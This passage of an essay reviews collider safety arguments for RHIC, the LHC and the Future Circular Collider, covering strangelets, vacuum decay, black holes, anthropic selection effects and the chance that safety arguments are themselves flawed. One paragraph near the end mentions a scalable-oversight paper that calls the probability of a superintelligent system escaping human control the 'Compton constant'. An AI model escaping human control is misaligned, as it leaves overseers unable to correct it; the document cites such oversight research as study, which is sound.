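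These thresholds are disputable because they leave out the benefits of the research, as Kent partly concedes, and because many people would give less weight to the unborn. Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is tolerable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent sees no reason why a natural risk should justify an avoidable one. The supernova limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year is borderline even by this lenient standard.

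None of the strangelet limits in the table meets Kent's standard. The strongest is 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, 2,000 times the weaker threshold of 10⁻¹⁵. Busza and colleagues reached a limit of about 10⁻²¹ for the whole run by adapting the supernova argument to iron collisions at lower energies. That would satisfy the weaker threshold, but it assumes that such collisions produce strangelets at least as readily as RHIC's do, and that a strangelet survives long enough to reach a star.

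The limits on vacuum decay are much tighter. Taken at face value, the limit for gold is 2 × 10⁻²⁷ a year, about 50,000 times below the 10⁻²² threshold that counts future lives. With the lowest abundance of heavy nuclei considered earlier, it would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, which meets the 10⁻¹⁵ threshold but not the 10⁻²² one.

Kent's thresholds, however, count only people on Earth, and a vacuum bubble would spread beyond Earth. If it eventually destroyed 50,000 other populations as large and long-lived as Kent imagines ours to be, the margin for gold would disappear. The margin for iron is 10 billion times larger and would remain under almost any such assumption, but relying on it means accepting that iron collisions are an adequate substitute for gold collisions.

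### The LHC reviews

CERN commissioned a safety report on the LHC from a panel of outside experts, who concluded in 2003 that there was no basis for any conceivable threat. It then asked five physicists, four of them from its own theory division, for an update before the machine started. In their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues restated the cosmic-ray argument. A cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ eV striking a proton at rest matches the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV. More than 3 × 10²² such particles have hit the Earth since it formed, while each of the LHC's two largest detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore repeated the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth alone. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and the visible universe has some 10²² similar stars, which brings the total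 to about 10³¹ repetitions.

For vacuum decay, Ellis and colleagues restated Hut and Rees's argument and cited the RHIC review in support. Their count of cosmic-ray collisions implies an upper limit of roughly 10⁻³¹ on the chance that the LHC's proton collisions trigger decay, far below either of Kent's thresholds.

The limit for the LHC's lead nuclei is weaker because they carry about 2.8 TeV per nucleon, and cosmic rays of that energy are rarer than those that match RHIC. Hut's formula gives about 10³² natural collisions, using the same abundance as for gold and leaving out the mass factor. The LHC was to make about as many heavy-ion collisions as RHIC, so the limit for the whole programme is near 2 × 10⁻²¹. Averaged over ten years of running, that is well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year but slightly above 10⁻²².

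Black holes needed far more analysis for the LHC than for RHIC, because in some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is strong enough at short distances for the LHC to create tiny black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly by Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed that process. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano therefore examined what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

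An electrically charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth or, if it were heavier, inside the Sun, so the survival of both is evidence that such black holes are harmless. A neutral one would cross the Earth at nearly the speed of light and hit something only about once on the way. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore not evidence that neutral black holes are harmless, and the LHC might make a few slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

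Giddings and Mangano used white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. Their argument depends on the distance beyond which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the remaining life of the solar system to do any damage. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Where there was uncertainty, Giddings and Mangano chose the pessimistic assumption, for instance that the most energetic cosmic rays are all heavy nuclei. They did not express the result as a probability, so it cannot be compared directly with Kent's thresholds.

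The counting argument is weakest for strangelets at the LHC. Dar and colleagues had calculated that their safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 50,000, because cosmic rays are much rarer at the higher energy. Their RHIC limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would rise to roughly 10⁻³, and they advised finding a better argument.

Ellis and colleagues used RHIC's own data to argue that the LHC should produce fewer strangelets than RHIC. Particles from RHIC's collisions appear in the proportions expected at a temperature of 1.6 trillion degrees, and they compare the chance of a strangelet forming there to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot, with fewer of the surplus protons and neutrons that a strangelet needs as raw material. Collisions of copper nuclei at RHIC followed the same pattern as gold, which supports using iron as a stand-in for heavier nuclei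 when arguing from the Moon. The argument for fewer strangelets at the LHC is good, but unlike the argument about vacuum decay, it depends on a theory of how particles form.

CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, the Future Circular Collider, would in its later stage collide protons at around 100 TeV. The most energetic cosmic rays produce collisions above that energy when they strike the atmosphere, so the argument about vacuum decay still applies, though with fewer natural collisions to draw on. The limits on black holes need a new calculation, because Giddings and Mangano worked them out for masses up to the LHC's 14 TeV. A cosmic ray would need about 50 times as much energy to make a 100 TeV black hole in a white dwarf as to make a 14 TeV one.

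## What survival so far can and cannot prove

Every limit on vacuum decay in the safety reviews starts from the observation that our past light cone contains a huge number of violent collisions and we are still here. But nobody would have survived to observe the alternative. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this problem in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), an extended version of a note in *Nature*. Suppose that vacuum decay destroys a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every region would be gone, and any observers would live in one of the rare exceptions, with no vacuum decay in their past. They could infer nothing about the rate of decay from their survival alone. This bias, which arises because only survivors can examine the record, is called an observation selection effect.

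At one decay every 10,000 years, the chance that a region lasts 13.7 billion years is about e^(−1,370,000), or one in a number with some 595,000 digits. The objection therefore works only if the universe has enough regions for a few to last that long. Bostrom had stated a similar condition in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of threats to humanity's future: there must be so many Earth-like planets that some were very likely to produce observers. An infinite universe would satisfy this condition. In a small universe, the existence of any observers would be evidence against such a high rate.

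### Why vacuum decay is the hardest case

Some of the evidence about the other collider hazards is free of this bias. No other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and we would still be alive to notice if one had. Stars more than 10 billion years old are still shining, although a star should capture a dangerous particle more easily than a planet does. The evidence would be biased if the destruction of one planet released particles that destroyed its neighbours, including Earth. But such a chain reaction would spread more slowly than light, so we would see the damage approaching.

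Vacuum decay gives no such warning, so every galaxy we see looks intact, however distant it is and whatever the rate of decay.

### The Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for a fact about our situation that could have been different for other observers. They chose the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, because observers on a planet that formed late exist only if their region of space has lasted longer.

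To put a number on this, suppose that decay strikes any given place at random, on average once in a time τ. The chance that the place survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ). If a planet forms at time t_p and takes a further time t_o to produce observers, its region has to last for both periods, which has the probability

e^(−(t_p + t_o)/τ) = e^(−t_p/τ) × e^(−t_o/τ).

The second factor does not depend on when the planet formed, so it drops out of the comparison between early and late planets. The comparison therefore does not require knowing how long intelligent life takes to evolve. This leaves the rate at which habitable planets form, multiplied by e^(−t_p/τ) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

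If τ were 1 billion years, for example, a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang would get about 60 times the weight of one that formed when the Earth did. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this weighting with a published model of planet formation, which allows for the build-up of heavy elements and for sterilisation by supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. They found that the probability of a planet forming as late as the Earth did is below 5 per cent if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1 per cent if τ is less than 1.1 billion years. At 99.9 per cent confidence, decay therefore strikes a given place less than about once in a billion years.

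To extend this limit to colliders, they used the RHIC review's claim that natural events would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing 10⁻⁹ a year by 1,000 gave an upper limit of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators, which they called "reassuringly small".

### Kent's reply and the revision

The first version of the paper applied this weighting to asteroids, strangelets and hostile robots as well as to vacuum decay. Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that this was a fundamental error. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, so early and late planets have the same chance of surviving long enough to produce observers. The rate of such catastrophes therefore cannot be inferred from the Earth's formation date. The weighting would be right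 only for a hazard that prevents planets from forming as effectively as it destroys them afterwards.

Kent also rejected the inference from natural events to accelerator risk. Under sufficiently conservative assumptions, the RHIC review showed only that natural disasters would be 10 times as frequent as artificial ones, which would make the limit 10⁻¹⁰ a year. The reviewers thought those assumptions unlikely, but a limit of 10⁻¹² holds only if the probability that they are true is small compared with 10⁻¹², and nobody had shown that. Kent also did not find 10⁻¹² reassuring for an event that would kill everyone and prevent all future generations.

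Tegmark and Bostrom revised the paper in December 2005 and thanked Kent for pointing out loopholes. For the slower hazards, they relied on the survival of other planets and old stars. They kept the weighting only for vacuum decay, where it meets Kent's condition. A bubble that passed through our region 5 billion years after the Big Bang would have destroyed the gas that later became the Sun and the Earth, so the period of risk starts at the Big Bang. The true fall-off should be even steeper, roughly e^(−(t/τ)⁴), because the past light cone of any place grows with time and includes more possible starting points for a bubble.

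The repaired argument still depends on the model of planet formation and on the assumption that the Earth is a typical home for observers. Tegmark and Bostrom expected errors in the planet model to change the result by about 20 per cent. They expected variations in the density of matter and in the decay rate to change it by about 10 per cent each.

### What happens to Hut's bound

Neither Kent nor Tegmark and Bostrom calculated how this changes Hut's bound, but it is easy to estimate roughly. If τ is at its lower limit of 1.1 billion years, an average of about 12 bubbles would have reached any given place in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, whereas Hut's reasoning allows about one. The limit on the chance of decay per collision therefore rises from 1/N to about 12/N, where N is the number of natural collisions. For gold nuclei at RHIC, the limit on the chance of decay over the whole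 programme rises from 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁵.

The bound for vacuum decay alone is far below Tegmark and Bostrom's 10⁻¹² a year, because their figure also has to cover strangelets and black holes. Their factor of 1,000 is much too pessimistic for vacuum decay. By the RHIC review's estimate, natural gold collisions outnumber RHIC's by more than 10²⁵ to one, so Kent's objection to the factor makes little difference here.

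Anyone who accepts the original objection but rejects the repair cannot use survival alone to bound the rate of decay, because 10³⁷ harmless collisions are compatible with any rate. The case for safety would then have to rest on theory.

### Is survival evidence after all?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, took the pessimistic side. Their title refers to the set of past catastrophes that nobody could discover, because they would have prevented the discoverers from existing. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if it does. Given that we exist, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

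PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the probability inferred from the historical record is 1/11, which Ćirković and colleagues say is 5.5 times too low. The discrepancy grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and for vacuum decay Q is exactly zero. They conclude that Hut and Rees's argument "should provide us no comfort", and they accuse the LHC safety report of the same error. They describe the argument as an inference from the survival of the Earth and the Moon, although Hut and Rees's count covers the whole past light cone. Their objection would apply to either version.

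The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, whether or not we could have had different evidence. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth threatened by supervolcanoes, and Jill, who lives on a safe Mars and studies the Earth's history. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out the Earthlings. She finds that none did, and Thomas argues that this should lower her estimate of the danger, but expects some philosophers to dispute even that. Jack has the same facts about eruptions. He also knows that he is Jack, but that seems irrelevant to how dangerous the volcanoes are.

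On this view, the factor of 5.5 does not apply to Jack's problem. It compares the true rate with the number of eruptions that survivors should expect to find if they already know the rate, but Jack has to infer the rate from the record. Life's survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and when Jack includes it, the correction cancels. In the extreme case, where every eruption is fatal, survival is like tossing a coin 1,000 times and getting tails every time, from which anyone would conclude that heads is improbable.

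Thomas then reworks the argument from the Earth's formation date. Tegmark and Bostrom had treated the existence of observers as given and used only the additional evidence from the date. If observers' existence counts as evidence too, the probability to use is that of surviving 13.7 billion years, e^(−13.7/τ) with τ in billions of years. This falls below 5 per cent when τ is less than about 4.5 billion years, a stronger limit than the 2.5 billion years that Tegmark and Bostrom obtained at the same confidence. Hut's bound per collision would then be about 3/N by Thomas's reasoning and 5.5/N by theirs. If either is right, the choice between them changes the bound by less than a factor of two.

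The comparison with Mars is imperfect for vacuum decay, because the same bubble would kill Jill before she could learn anything from it, but Thomas's main argument does not need her. The disagreement is over how to describe the evidence. In a large enough universe, some region with observers will almost certainly survive even if decay is frequent, but it is far from certain that this particular region will. On Thomas's view, we can use the more specific fact that this region has survived, and reason about chances in the ordinary way without first asking how likely we were to exist. That seems the more natural approach, but Thomas acknowledges that it is contentious among philosophers in the field. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also defends using the historical record in the straightforward way, while admitting that many smart people disagree. One of them is the philosopher Toby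 Ord, who, as Thomas notes, treats the anthropic shadow as a form of survivorship bias in *The Precipice* (2020).

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord had earlier raised a broader difficulty, which would remain even if everyone agreed about survival. A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound and ¬A for its being unsound. The probability we need is then

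P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 10⁻⁹, but there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the overall risk and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻⁶, so the overall risk is about 1,000 times the reported figure.

The total risk is still 10⁻⁶ if we replace 10⁻⁹ with Hut's limit of 10⁻²⁶ or the iron limit of 10⁻³⁶. Once a limit is far below the chance that the argument is wrong, lowering it further barely changes the total. To keep the total near 10⁻²⁶ with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, we would have to be confident that the risk is no more than about 10⁻²³ even if the argument is wrong.

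An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals attract, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may have a lower error rate, but physicists also make mistakes. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Dar and colleagues' argument about strangelets has around 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3 per cent chance of error.

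Ord and colleagues also cite the observation selection effect as a flaw in RHIC's safety case that went unnoticed for the first five years of operation. If Thomas is right, the safety case was sound on this point, and Ord and colleagues endorsed a mistaken correction. Either way, capable people misjudged the argument, which supports Ord and colleagues' general claim.

The weakest part of the calculation is P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues chose 1 in 1,000 as an illustration and admit that nobody has much idea of the true value. It could be very low, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Even if Hut had miscounted the cosmic rays, a collider could destroy the vacuum only if a lower-energy vacuum existed and a collision could produce a bubble large enough to grow. Ord and colleagues reply that anyone who wants to use a very low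 value should argue for it. For the LHC, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, P(X|¬A) would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought that the safety report had not established this and should not be treated as conclusive.

Critics have asked whether such reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so the remote possibilities of disaster from dropping it and from not dropping it cancel, and dropping it seems no more dangerous. This answer is less helpful for a new experiment, where people can usually imagine some mechanism for disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, raised a related worry in the blog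 post *Should We Ban Physics?*. He argued that a policy requiring an exact natural precedent, proposed at a conference on catastrophic risk, would have ruled out purifying radium and would rule out the LHC, because its collisions are not exactly like those of cosmic rays.

Ord and colleagues, who do not propose a ban, recommend independent arguments because two are less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone. They praise Giddings and Mangano's work on black holes for this reason. It relies first on evaporation, then on the likelihood that any black holes that did not evaporate would keep their electric charge, and finally on the survival of dense stars. Each later argument matters only if the previous one fails.

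Vacuum decay also has a second safety argument, Strumia's calculation that two colliding particles almost never produce a coherent bubble. The calculation uses quantum field theory and does not rely on our survival, so the selection effect cannot undermine it. If this argument and the cosmic-ray count each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of each other, the chance of both failing would be one in a million. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if both fail, the overall risk would be 10⁻⁹. The arguments are not fully independent, since both assume the same general picture of vacuum decay and Strumia's covers only the Higgs field. Still, adding a second argument lowers the overall risk far more than making the first argument's estimate a few orders of magnitude smaller.

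### Compton, Bostrom and Rees

In his 2002 survey, Bostrom compares collider fears with the Manhattan Project worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He finds cosmic rays more reassuring than theory, because physicists run experiments precisely when they are unsure what will happen. He cites Dar and colleagues and Turner and Wilczek for this argument, rather than Hut. He also warns against treating past survival as proof of resilience, but does not yet apply that warning to cosmic rays.

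The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped work on the bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded three in a million. Engels, Baek and colleagues, including Tegmark, apply the story to artificial intelligence in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), though they describe it as apocryphal and give Compton's figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten times higher. They call the probability that a superintelligent system escapes human control the "Compton constant", and hope to estimate it from contests in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. There is no natural evidence about this risk comparable to the cosmic-ray record.

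Rees returned to colliders in his book *On the Future* (2018). *This astronomer fears a physics experiment could swallow up the entire universe* (Powell, 2018) reports that he considered the dangers unlikely but wrote that "given the stakes, they should not be ignored". Powell dismisses vacuum decay because it has not happened in 13.7 billion years, the inference that Tegmark and Bostrom attacked and Thomas defends. After several newspapers presented the book as a warning about the LHC, Rees said in Live Science's *No, Particle Accelerators Will Not Destroy the Planet, But Humans Might* that he had meant the opposite, and that nature's own experiments were the main reassurance. The NZ Herald quotes the book's caution, which is about experiments that create conditions "with no precedent, even in the cosmos". For such an experiment, N is zero and Hut's method gives no limit.
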